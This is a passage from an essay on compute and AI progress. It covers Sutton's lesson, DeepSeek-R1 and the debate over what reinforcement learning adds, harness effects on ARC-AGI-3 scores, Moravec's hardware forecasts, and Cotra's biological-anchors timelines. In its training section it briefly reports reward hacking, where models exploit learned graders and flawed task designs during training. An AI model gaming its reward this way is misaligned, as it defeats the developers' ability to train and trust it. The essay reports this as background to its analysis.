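DeepSeek-R1-Zero looks like a good example of what Sutton recommended. Its designers rewarded correct results and left the model to find its own way of reasoning. They skipped the usual training on human solutions because they thought human patterns might limit what the model discovered, which is close to Sutton's argument. When the model drops one line of reasoning and tries another, it is carrying out a search that no programmer wrote. Using votes or checkers to choose among several attempts adds more search from outside the model.

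DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so for the second model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added some readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward accommodated human preferences but slightly lowered performance.

But unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves, this method couldn't start from random text. A network with random weights would practically never produce a correct proof or program, so every advantage would be zero. The model first has to learn from human writing until some of its attempts succeed, which is one reason Sutton doesn't regard language models as the best example of his lesson.

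### New abilities or better use of old ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested how much pretrained models could already do before reinforcement learning. They gave the models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem, both before and after this training, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

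Lucky guesses don't explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to 25 problems it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where it's very hard to pass all the tests by guessing. They concluded that the training makes a model find its good solutions more often but lose some rarer ones. Distillation from a stronger model did let the weaker one solve new problems.

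Yue and colleagues tested fairly small models and left open whether much more training would change the result. Khatri and colleagues describe an experiment called ProRL, in which 16,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model solution strategies that the original lacked. Epoch AI also maintains that reinforcement learning has enabled models to complete some long tasks that they previously could not complete with any amount of thinking time. The disagreement continued in 2026 with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, whose title directly contradicts Yue and colleagues.

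Both sides could be right about different tasks. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will finish the job about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it will finish about 36% of the time. The model has learned no new steps, but it can now regularly do a job that it almost never finished before. Yue and colleagues used short problems, where a few hundred attempts can make up for unreliable steps.

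This result still matters for the hardware-first view. If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing skills reliable, the range of those skills depends on pretraining, and reinforcement learning that uses little compute can't replace pretraining indefinitely.

### Mathematics by late 2026

Mathematics suits this kind of training because a program can check many of the answers. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that o1 had scored 74% on a high-school mathematics exam. Two years later it reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest part, and had helped to solve long-standing open problems.

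OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) also credits an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with solving the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that in any network of points and lines that stays connected if you remove any one line, you can choose closed loops that together use every line exactly twice.

These are a company's statements about its own products, so they deserve some caution. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that five scores on OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra changed after publication, including a competitor's FrontierMath result. Knuth's account of the problem Claude solved is better evidence in this respect, because he had worked on it himself and wasn't selling a model.

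The pretrained models of 2025 probably would not have solved such problems in a few hundred attempts. But the newer systems also had better pretraining, and outsiders can't run the comparison that Yue and colleagues made. The results show that pretraining and reinforcement learning together can produce new mathematics, but not how much each contributed.

### Tasks that somebody has to build

Most tasks don't have answers that can be checked exactly. DeepSeek avoided learned graders for reasoning tasks because models exploit the graders' mistakes during long training, a problem called reward hacking. It had no exact test for general helpfulness, so it trained a grader on 66,000 pairs of better and worse answers. It used learned graders in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because more steps could lead to reward hacking. When OpenAI asked people to compare an early version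 of o1 with GPT-4o, they strongly preferred o1 for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

To train models on more than mathematics and programming contests, developers buy environments, simulated workplaces with tasks and a way to score the result. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that website copies used for training often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. OpenAI spent an estimated $9 billion on research compute in 2025, so $1 billion is a substantial expense even for a leading company.

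This is the kind of human work Brooks wanted to count. Sutton's defenders can reply that an environment defines success but not how to achieve it, just as the rules of Go don't contain any strategy. But the comparison is limited, because the rules of Go fit on a page and cover every possible game, while a copy of a shopping website covers only that site.

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that good tasks and compute are complementary, so a developer who skimps on one wastes the other. The company estimates that an average task uses $2,400 worth of compute over its lifetime, which would justify paying well for the task. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its estimate assumes 64 attempts per task, a number it takes from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reports 16, which would lower the estimate to $600. The general argument still seems right,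 because using more compute on a badly designed task mainly teaches the model to exploit the design.

Companies can hire people to build environments, so the need for them only slightly weakens the sufficiency claim. It could still delay progress in jobs where success takes months to judge or where experts disagree about it.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, published a result in September 2026 that separates the effect of a model from that of the software around it. Reasoning models had started poorly on these tests. In 2024, ARC Prize found that o1 scored only modestly on the first set of puzzles, despite its success on the AIME. The third set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games whose rules and goals the player must discover without instructions. Players score higher the fewer actions they need compared with people.

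A harness is the software that passes information between a model and a task and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarize a long history.

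| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
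| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The best scores differ by 37 points, and the higher one cost less, so extra compute during the test doesn't explain the gap. OpenAI had described the likely reason in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. In long games, it also lost the record of its oldest moves. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of tokens it wrote to a sixth.

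More reasoning helped in the Standard harness, where Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. The cost fell as well, probably because a better understanding of the game reduced the number of actions needed to finish it. But Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with a little. In the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference, but every score was so close to 100% that there was little room for improvement.

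Brooks can fairly cite this as a case where human engineering outside the model made a very large difference. But the engineers added no knowledge of the games. They only let the model keep its own work, which is a very general method of the kind Sutton favors. The harness also can't explain most of Astra's advantage over its predecessor, Sol. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% on the private games, 55 points less than Astra. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, so we can't tell how much of that gain came from compute and how much from better methods.

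Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels when it ran in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. This partly answers Brooks's complaint that machines need far more examples than people, although Astra had an enormous amount of training before its first game. ARC Prize does not claim the result shows human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

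Sol scored 7.8% at least partly because it lacked access to its own earlier reasoning, which OpenAI's products already provided. The Next Web notes that any developer can use the same features, and that Nvidia built a harness with which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level. Someone who saw only Sol's score might have concluded that the model lacked an important idea or needed much more compute. A low score on a new kind of test can therefore be a poor guide to how long an obstacle will last, especially before engineers have adapted the surrounding software to the task.

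## Moravec's figures and dates against the record

Moravec forecast both when computers would be powerful enough to match people and when machines would actually match them. Readers often confuse the two kinds of forecast, partly because in 1976 he used "human equivalence" to mean computing power alone. According to Infobae, when a journalist asked him in 2026 whether his 1988 prediction still held, he said things were more or less on course.

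| Written | Power of a human brain, operations a second | Date for the hardware | Date for human-level machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 10¹² | $1 million machine by about 1986 | None |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer before 2010, $1,000 computer by 2030 | Robots with human intelligence common by about 2038 |
| 1991 | 10¹³ | Within fifty years | Robots with most human abilities, 2030–2040 |
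| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Home computer before 2030 | All human skills matched by about 2048 |

The date Moravec gave in 1988 for robots is in the first sentence of his book *Mind Children*, which Kirkus Reviews quoted at the time. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) set out the stages by which robots would get there. He gave similar dates elsewhere. He told Wired in 1995 that by 2040 there would be no job that people did better than robots, according to Elon University's collection of old predictions. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

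Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough power for human-level AI by 2010. *Hans Moravec*, an index page for the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes a misreading of this as a prediction of human-level AI itself by that year. Infobae reported in a headline that he predicted human-level AI in 2028, but that is when his projection of computing power reached his estimate for the brain. He allowed ten more years in the book's first sentence. He also gave dates for the robots, which are still in the future, so it is wrong to defend him by saying he forecast only hardware.

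In the late 1990s, Moravec expected cheap hardware to match the human brain before 2030 and robots to reach human level by about 2050. When he claimed that enough computing power would lead to human-level AI, he was therefore allowing about twenty years for the programs to catch up.

### When the hardware arrived

The date in Moravec's 1976 forecast was much too early. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec 2004) describes a machine that Virginia Tech built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. It did over 10 trillion operations a second, or about 1.7 trillion for each million dollars, so the power he had expected $1 million to buy in 1986 was available at that price by 2004 at the latest.

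His later hardware forecasts did better. By the end of the 1970s he thought an effort like that of the weapons laboratories could reach a trillion operations a second in about twenty years. ASCI Red, a supercomputer at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, passed that speed in December 1996. The Virginia Tech machine met his 1988 forecast for a $10 million supercomputer about six years early. In 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L became the first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Moravec had expected in 1998 that the largest machines would be more than powerful enough within a decade.

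The date for a $1,000 machine depends on what one counts:

- Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card with a list price of $999 in 2018, could do just over 10¹⁴ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that neural networks use.
- In the more precise 32-bit arithmetic, the RTX 5090 reached about the same speed in January 2025. Its list price was $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money.
- A desktop processor with 16 cores, each completing four instructions in each of 5 billion cycles a second, does 320,000 MIPS. By this literal count, home computers are still about 300 times too slow.

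The first two figures are peak speeds for the card alone, and a complete computer costs more. But neural networks run on graphics chips, so they are fairer figures than the third, and by either one Moravec's forecast of "before 2030" came true early.

Moravec was less accurate about the pace. He put a personal computer of 1997 at over 100 MIPS, about 20 doublings short of 100 million MIPS. He believed that computers had begun doubling in power every year and might soon double even faster. At one doubling a year, home computers would have reached 100 million MIPS in 2017. By the 32-bit count they took until 2025, or about 17 months per doubling. The acceleration didn't last, but he had left a wide margin for slower growth.

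Moravec's date of about 2030 was less stable than it looks. He could keep it after raising his estimate of the brain's power only because the price of computing had been falling faster than he had assumed. In 2004 he also misremembered his 1988 forecast, giving the machine's price as $10,000 instead of $1,000.

In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating the computing power needed to match the brain. Estimates based on neurons and their connections mostly fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a range that includes Moravec's target of 10¹⁴. Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ was unlikely to be needed.

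Moravec's 1998 figure is a tenth of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ and within the main range, while his 1976 figure is below the range. If 10¹⁵ is right, Nvidia's H100 chip provided enough computing power by 2022, but it cost about $30,000. If 10¹⁷ is right, cheap computers as powerful as a brain are still well out of reach. Moravec therefore correctly forecast when a certain amount of computing would become cheap, but we can't say that this amount equals a brain's.

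### Enough to run a mind, far too little to train one

GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If we count Moravec's 100 million MIPS as 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, training it on his home computer would take

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10¹¹ seconds

or about 6,300 years. The factory computer that he imagined for training robots, 1,000 times as powerful, would take a little over six years. To finish in three months, a company would need about 25,000 of the home computers.

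Running a model takes much less computation than training it. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's size, but GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and so needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Moravec's home computer could in principle produce 285 tokens a second, far faster than anyone talks, if its memory could supply the weights quickly enough. Training GPT-3 on the same machine would take about 98 years.

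The units match only roughly, because some instructions do no arithmetic and others do many operations at once. Chips also spend part of a training run waiting for data, so their actual speed is well below the peak. Even if the conversion is off by a factor of ten in either direction, training GPT-4 would still take between 630 and 63,000 years.

Moravec's comparison with the retina estimates how fast a finished program has to work, so it could not have revealed how much computation training would take. That also depends on how many examples the program needs and how much calculation it does on each one, which depend on the training method. By his figure, a human brain does about 6 × 10²² operations in its first twenty years. GPT-4's training used over 300 times as many, and GPT-4 still couldn't do many things that a twenty-year-old can. Part of the reason may be that people are born with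 much that evolution has already worked out, whereas the network started from random weights.

So a forecaster in 1998 who accepted Moravec's figure could have predicted fairly well when people would be able to run a capable model at home, but would have had no way of knowing how large a computer was needed to train it.

### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

Moravec forecast how much computing power a fixed sum of money would buy. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI studied 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that computing speed per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes a little over eight years, rather than Moravec's five. But spending on the largest projects did not stay fixed. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold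 a year since 2016.

The table applies these rates to the seven years before GPT-4's release in 2023. Its total uses the growth rate for notable models given earlier, 4.1-fold a year. The third row is the part of the total that the first two don't explain.

| Source of growth in training compute | Factor, 2016–2023 | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Larger budgets | 460 | 62% |
| More 32-bit speed per dollar | 7 | 20% |
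| Everything else | 6 | 18% |
| Total | About 19,500 | 100% |

Much of the third row probably comes from chips that do less precise arithmetic much faster, so it's reasonable to credit some of it to hardware. Even if we credit all of it to hardware, better chips account for 38% of the growth. These figures are rough because the three growth rates come from different sets of chips and models.

If budgets had stayed at their 2016 level, better chips alone would have had to make up the factor of 460, which would have taken another 22 years at the slower rate, or 11 to 12 years if we credit the whole third row to chips. A training run of GPT-4's size would then have become affordable between about 2035 and 2045. This is the clearest failure of the dating claim in the record, though in an unusual direction, since progress came sooner than chip prices implied.

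Moravec blamed AI's long stall at 1 MIPS on a roughly thousandfold fall in spending per machine, but he didn't expect a similar rise. In 1998 he wrote that AI research would have to wait for computing power to become more affordable. He saw no reason to tie up a $20 million computer "to develop one ersatz-human" when people were plentiful, and thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their brains cost about $1,000.

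That reasoning compares one machine with one worker, but a company that has trained a model can run any number of copies. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of the chips and energy for training GPT-4 at about $40 million, or $4 per customer if spread over 10 million customers. If Moravec had applied his own idea of copying trained software to the cost of training, he might have expected companies to spend far more than $1,000 on training a machine.

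### Mathematics before housework

The 1991 essay gave a timetable for general-purpose robots:

| Dates | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Reptile | Following fixed programs for jobs such as cleaning a bathroom or cooking a meal |
| 2010–2020 | Small mammal | Learning from rewards and punishments |
| 2020–2030 | Monkey | Rehearsing a task in a simulated world before doing it |
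| 2030–2040 | Human | Reasoning |

The first stage didn't happen on time. In 2010 home robots mostly vacuumed floors. Moravec had estimated that this stage required a billion operations a second, and by 2004 Seegrid, the company he co-founded, was building vehicles with about that much power on board, so a lack of computing power didn't cause the delay. By then Moravec compared that speed to the brainpower of a guppy, though in 1991 he had compared it to that of a reptile.

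Moravec was closer to right about how robots would learn. In his second stage, a robot raises or lowers numerical weights on its possible actions according to whether the result was good, which is a simple form of reinforcement learning. In the third, it practices in a simulated kitchen, hitting its elbow on a cabinet many times, before it cooks in the real one. Engineers now commonly train legged robots to walk by reinforcement learning in a simulator, but they use neural networks on highly parallel chips. In the same essay, Moravec had listed both neural nets and massive parallelism among the "well publicized fads" of the 1980s.

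The success of language models in mathematics and programming only partly reversed the order Moravec predicted, though people sometimes describe it as a full reversal. He put reasoning last for robots, but he expected ordinary AI programs to keep improving at it separately and to be "quite superhuman" after 40 years, or about 2031. He had noticed that reasoning is easier for computers than seeing and moving, which is now called Moravec's paradox. He explained this by saying that perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, but abstract thought over perhaps 100,000.

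In 1998 Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that rising computer power slowly floods. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. So he predicted that machines would prove theorems before they could do housework. But he was wrong to put social interaction on the peaks, because machines could hold a convincing conversation long before they could reliably unload a dishwasher.

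Moravec was also wrong about where common sense would come from. In 1991 he gave the example of a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. He thought the fastest way to fix such problems was to build robots that learned about the physical world from the bottom up. Language models learned enough to avoid that mistake from text alone.

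Robots have improved, but they are far behind the 1991 timetable. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data, though it still made mistakes. That October the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 household robot. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it, a person wearing a headset was controlling it remotely, and putting three items in a dishwasher took about five minutes. In the Tufts experiment, the best general robot model tested failed most of its attempts at a three-block Tower of Hanoi, at a time when language models were solving research problems in mathematics.

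### Do robots lack data or computing power?

A defender of the hardware-first view can reply that robots have progressed slowly because they lack data. Language models could learn from the internet, but nobody had spent decades recording what hands feel when they fold a shirt. If so, the slow progress doesn't show that computing power is unimportant.

The hardware supports the first half of this reply. In August 2025 Nvidia began selling Jetson Thor, a $3,499 computer for robots that draws up to 130 watts and does several times 10¹⁴ low-precision operations a second. A robot can therefore now carry more computing power than Moravec estimated for a human brain, and over 100,000 times what he thought the first useful household robots would need. Unless the true requirement is near the top of Carlsmith's range, a lack of onboard computing power no longer explains why robots are clumsy.

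Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, has argued in an essay that simulations and videos of people can supplement data from real robots but can't replace it. Levine says many readers thought the answer was obvious but split about evenly on whether he was right. One commenter expected robots with human-like hands to learn mostly from recordings of people, which are cheap and plentiful. Another objected that robots can't practise for 18 years as children do, and that even if a million of them learned in parallel, processing their experience might take more computing power than anyone has. This commenter put a child's brain at about 10²⁰ operations a second, a million times Moravec's figure, without explaining why.

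Self-driving cars are good evidence for the importance of data, because Waymo's system learned a difficult physical task after an enormous amount of practice. Physical Intelligence trained its first general model in 2024 on about 10,000 hours of robot data, less than the 16,000 hours that LeCun estimates a four-year-old has been awake. In November 2025, another company, Generalist, announced that it had collected 270,000 hours and that its robots improved predictably as the data grew. But it also reported that models with a billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data, while those with seven billion kept improving. If that is right, robots need both more data and more training compute. Generalist was describing its own product, so the finding needs independent confirmation.

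Data may not be enough either. Brooks argued in a 2025 essay that today's humanoid robots won't become dexterous by watching videos, because human hands depend on touch, which videos don't record. Faster chips won't solve the engineering problems of building better hands and touch sensors.

The data reply therefore leaves the necessity claim intact but weakens the sufficiency claim, since robots have had the computing power Moravec specified and still can't do the work. How much depends on whether money can fix the data shortage. A thousand robots working 16 hours a day would collect 5.8 million hours in a year, over 20 times as much as Generalist had. If that is enough, the delay will have been mostly due to a lack of investment. Moravec himself expected robots to need more than that. He wrote in 1991 that a robot would need the kind of instinctive knowledge that evolution took millions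 of years to give us, such as how hard to throw a stone, and that building simulators good enough to teach it would take "a large community of patient researchers".

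## Forecasting AI timelines from computing power

Moravec estimated how much computing power a machine needs to run a human-like mind, but not how much is needed to train one. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the training requirement in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she defined as AI that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

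*Biological Anchors* (2022), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, breaks the method into four steps. The forecaster estimates how much computation the brain does, then how much it would take to train a network of that power with today's methods. The forecaster then lowers the second estimate to allow for better methods in future, and finds the year in which somebody could pay for that much computation.

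### Six estimates of the compute

Cotra had no direct way to measure the compute needed to train transformative AI, so she estimated it using six comparisons with biology. She called them anchors and gave each a weight. The medians and weights in the table come from Epoch AI's guide to her report.

| Anchor | What sets the amount of compute | Median, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
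| Short horizon | Training a brain-like network on tasks that give feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
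| Evolution | The activity of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low.

The lifetime anchor is closest to Moravec's way of thinking. At Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 32 years, only three times as many as it took to train GPT-3. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher than the brain's total, because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because a low figure would have implied that the largest systems of 2020 already had a good chance of being transformative.

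For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. The resulting compute estimate is 17 orders of magnitude above the largest training runs of 2022.

The three horizon anchors carry most of the weight. For these,

training compute = *F* × *n* × *H*

*F* is the compute a model uses to process as much information as a person takes in during one second. Cotra set it near the computing power of the brain. *n* is the number of training examples, which she estimated from the scaling laws of 2020. *H* is the effective horizon, the number of such seconds needed to determine whether a change made the model better or worse. This takes almost no time for a model predicting the next word, but might take months for one learning to run a company.

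Cotra considered the horizon length, *H*, her largest source of uncertainty. In her table of medians, a horizon a thousand times longer raises the required compute about 300-fold.

### From an amount of compute to a date

She then projected three trends. Better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors. The price of computing would halve every two and a half years and level off after a millionfold improvement. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

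With a halving time of two and a half years for methods as well, effective compute after 2025 grows by

1.32 (methods) × 1.32 (prices) × 1.41 (spending) ≈ 2.5 times a year

The probability of transformative AI by a given year is then the share of her estimates of the computing power required that a developer could afford by then. It came to about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

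In 2022 Cotra moved her own median ten years earlier, to 2040. A later comparison by Epoch AI lists her revised probabilities as 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She had come to think that automating AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could then develop the rest. This is a lower bar than automating science in general. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computing a dollar bought in 2020. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, that mistake accounts for about two and a half years of the change.

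The same comparison includes forecasts that rely much less on compute, and in 2020 these methods gave much later dates than compute-based ones. One was based on how often other ambitious research goals succeed per year of effort, and it gave an 11% probability of human-level AI by 2050. Another projected the rate of important new insights and gave a probability of 8%.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the whole approach was a mistake. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is an imagined dialogue in which he argues with Moravec, with Open Philanthropy and with several people in between. (It repeats the misreading that Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010.)

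He wrote that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first has a trend that anyone can extrapolate. He agreed that available computing power will eventually exceed what is required, since the first keeps rising and the second keeps falling, but he saw no way to find out when.

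He did not think biology could supply the missing line. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. In his view they also use computation so differently that the brain's total is no better a guide. This comparison goes a little too far, since a network's performance follows its training compute more closely than its power supply. But scaling laws only relate networks to one another, so they don't show how much compute a network would need to match a brain.

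Yudkowsky also checked past results against the assumption that better methods only halve the compute needed every two to three years. If that were true, techniques from 2017 or earlier, without the transformer, should have matched GPT-2 with about twice its compute, and techniques from 2006 should have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He found both implausible. The later experiments on LSTMs support him on GPT-2, since Gundlach and colleagues measured gaps of 8 to 29 times even in tiny models. Researchers have since built much better recurrent networks, but with ideas that nobody had in 2017.

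One reply is that Cotra's estimate works as a rough upper limit, because by the time somebody can afford to train an enormous network by brute force, somebody will have done that or found a cheaper way. Epoch AI calls the method a "soft upper bound" in this sense. Defending the estimate this way means giving up the necessity claim and keeping the sufficiency claim, so the estimate can only supply a latest date. The defense also fails if brute force would never work, which Yudkowsky thought likely. Cotra herself used the result as a central estimate, because a lack of data, regulation and other obstacles could cause delays that the calculation leaves out.

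Yudkowsky gave mixture-of-experts models as an example of how knowledge might change the requirement. They might let developers train parts of a large network with less computing power, though he didn't expect the technique to succeed. Leading developers now use it widely. His mistake somewhat supports his argument that nobody could have plotted the right improvements in advance.

He also quoted Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years ahead. Cotra's forecast of 2050 fits the rule exactly. The match is a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that any of her inputs is wrong, and someone who said "thirty years" in 2005 might still be right.

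### Which inputs were wrong

By 2026 Cotra's median looked much too late to many forecasters, although nobody had yet built the kind of AI whose arrival she was forecasting. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reviews the inputs using a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared forecasts with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Crox assessed Tom Davidson's updated version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research and moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

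Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They ignored the fact that training runs were getting longer. Their large error was on algorithmic progress, which they assumed would be about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's estimate is 200%. By Alexander's figures, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, its forecast for human-level AI moved to 2030.

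Cotra's rate came mainly from one study. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, because researchers could not yet work on it directly, as they can on a narrow test with a clear score. Alexander thinks the AlexNet rate is too slow instead, because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found the best savings, and methods improve faster on hard tasks at the frontier.

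She had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". The blogger nostalgebraist quoted this at the time and complained that she had spent her effort on the wrong parts.

The forecast depends heavily on how fast methods are assumed to improve. The medium-horizon anchor is about 10¹¹ times the 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it closes that gap in 20 years. Raising only the rate of improvement in methods, from 30% to 200% a year, increases growth to about 8.3-fold and shortens the wait to 12 years. Correcting the other inputs as well gives 10.7-fold growth and a wait of less than 11 years. Choosing a horizon a thousand times longer adds four and a half years at 3.6-fold growth and less than two and a half at 10.7-fold. This is why Alexander writes that the strange anchors hardly mattered. The highest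 and lowest roughly cancelled out, and using only the brain-based anchor with a horizon of hours to days would have given nearly the same date.

He concludes that the approach was sound and that one badly estimated number spoiled the forecast. Calling the approach sound is too generous. He notes that the corrected date of 2030 "matches the current vibes", but matching current expectations doesn't test a forecast. The growth of spending, prices and methods could be checked by 2026, but not the amount of compute that human-level AI needs. Epoch AI's 200% figure is also uncertain, because the study behind it gave a range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

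Alexander's argument is stronger on Yudkowsky's prediction that the method would change. He counts one break in the trend since 2020, reasoning models in 2024, and doesn't think it was large enough to invalidate Cotra's calculation. But he thinks Yudkowsky had a good argument for earlier dates, that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better long before 2050.

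The original report gave early dates too little probability partly because Cotra left out some of the uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn pointed out that she had used a wide range of values for the compute requirement but single values for how quickly compute prices would halve and how quickly better methods would halve the requirement. Had she varied these too, the forecast would have allowed for faster progress in methods, and the probability for 2030 would have been higher than 8%.

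### A millionfold gap in effective compute

Forecasts of this kind all use the same short calculation. Let *G* be the factor by which effective compute must still grow, *h* the yearly growth of physical compute and *m* the yearly gain from better methods. The wait in years is

*T* = ln *G* ÷ ln(*h* × *m*)

Suppose human-level AI needs a million times the effective compute of today's best models. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and methods don't improve, reaching that level takes ln(1,000,000) ÷ ln(5), or 8.6 years. If methods also improve threefold a year, it takes 5.1 years, and if they improve tenfold a year, it takes 3.5.

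| Growth still needed | Cheaper chips alone, at Moravec's rate | Physical compute grows 5-fold a year | And methods improve 3-fold | And methods improve 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold | 15 years | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Millionfold | 30 years | 8.6 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Billionfold | 45 years | 12.9 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Trillionfold | 60 years | 17.2 | 10.2 | 7.1 |

The first column of waits comes closest to Moravec's original claim about when AI would arrive, which assumed a fixed budget and falling prices. The other columns also depend on investors and researchers.

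Nobody knows which row is right. Cotra's lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹³, a wider range than the table's rows cover. The column is uncertain too. Under Epoch AI's range for the yearly gain from methods, 2-fold to 50-fold, a millionfold increase could take anywhere from six years down to two and a half. The growth of physical compute is fairly well measured by comparison, but it's the only one of these three quantities that a hardware-first forecaster can read off a chart.

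Faster growth in computing power narrows the range of possible dates but doesn't make the threshold any less uncertain. If computing power grows 15-fold a year, a millionfold error in estimating the threshold moves the date by only five years, compared with thirty at Moravec's rate.

The formula also treats *h* and *m* as separate, but if better methods depend on large experiments, *m* will fall when *h* does.

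### Task length instead of FLOP

Many forecasters now start from what AI systems can do. The research organisation METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to complete them. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating their chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. It measures task difficulty in human working time, and an AI system may finish much sooner.

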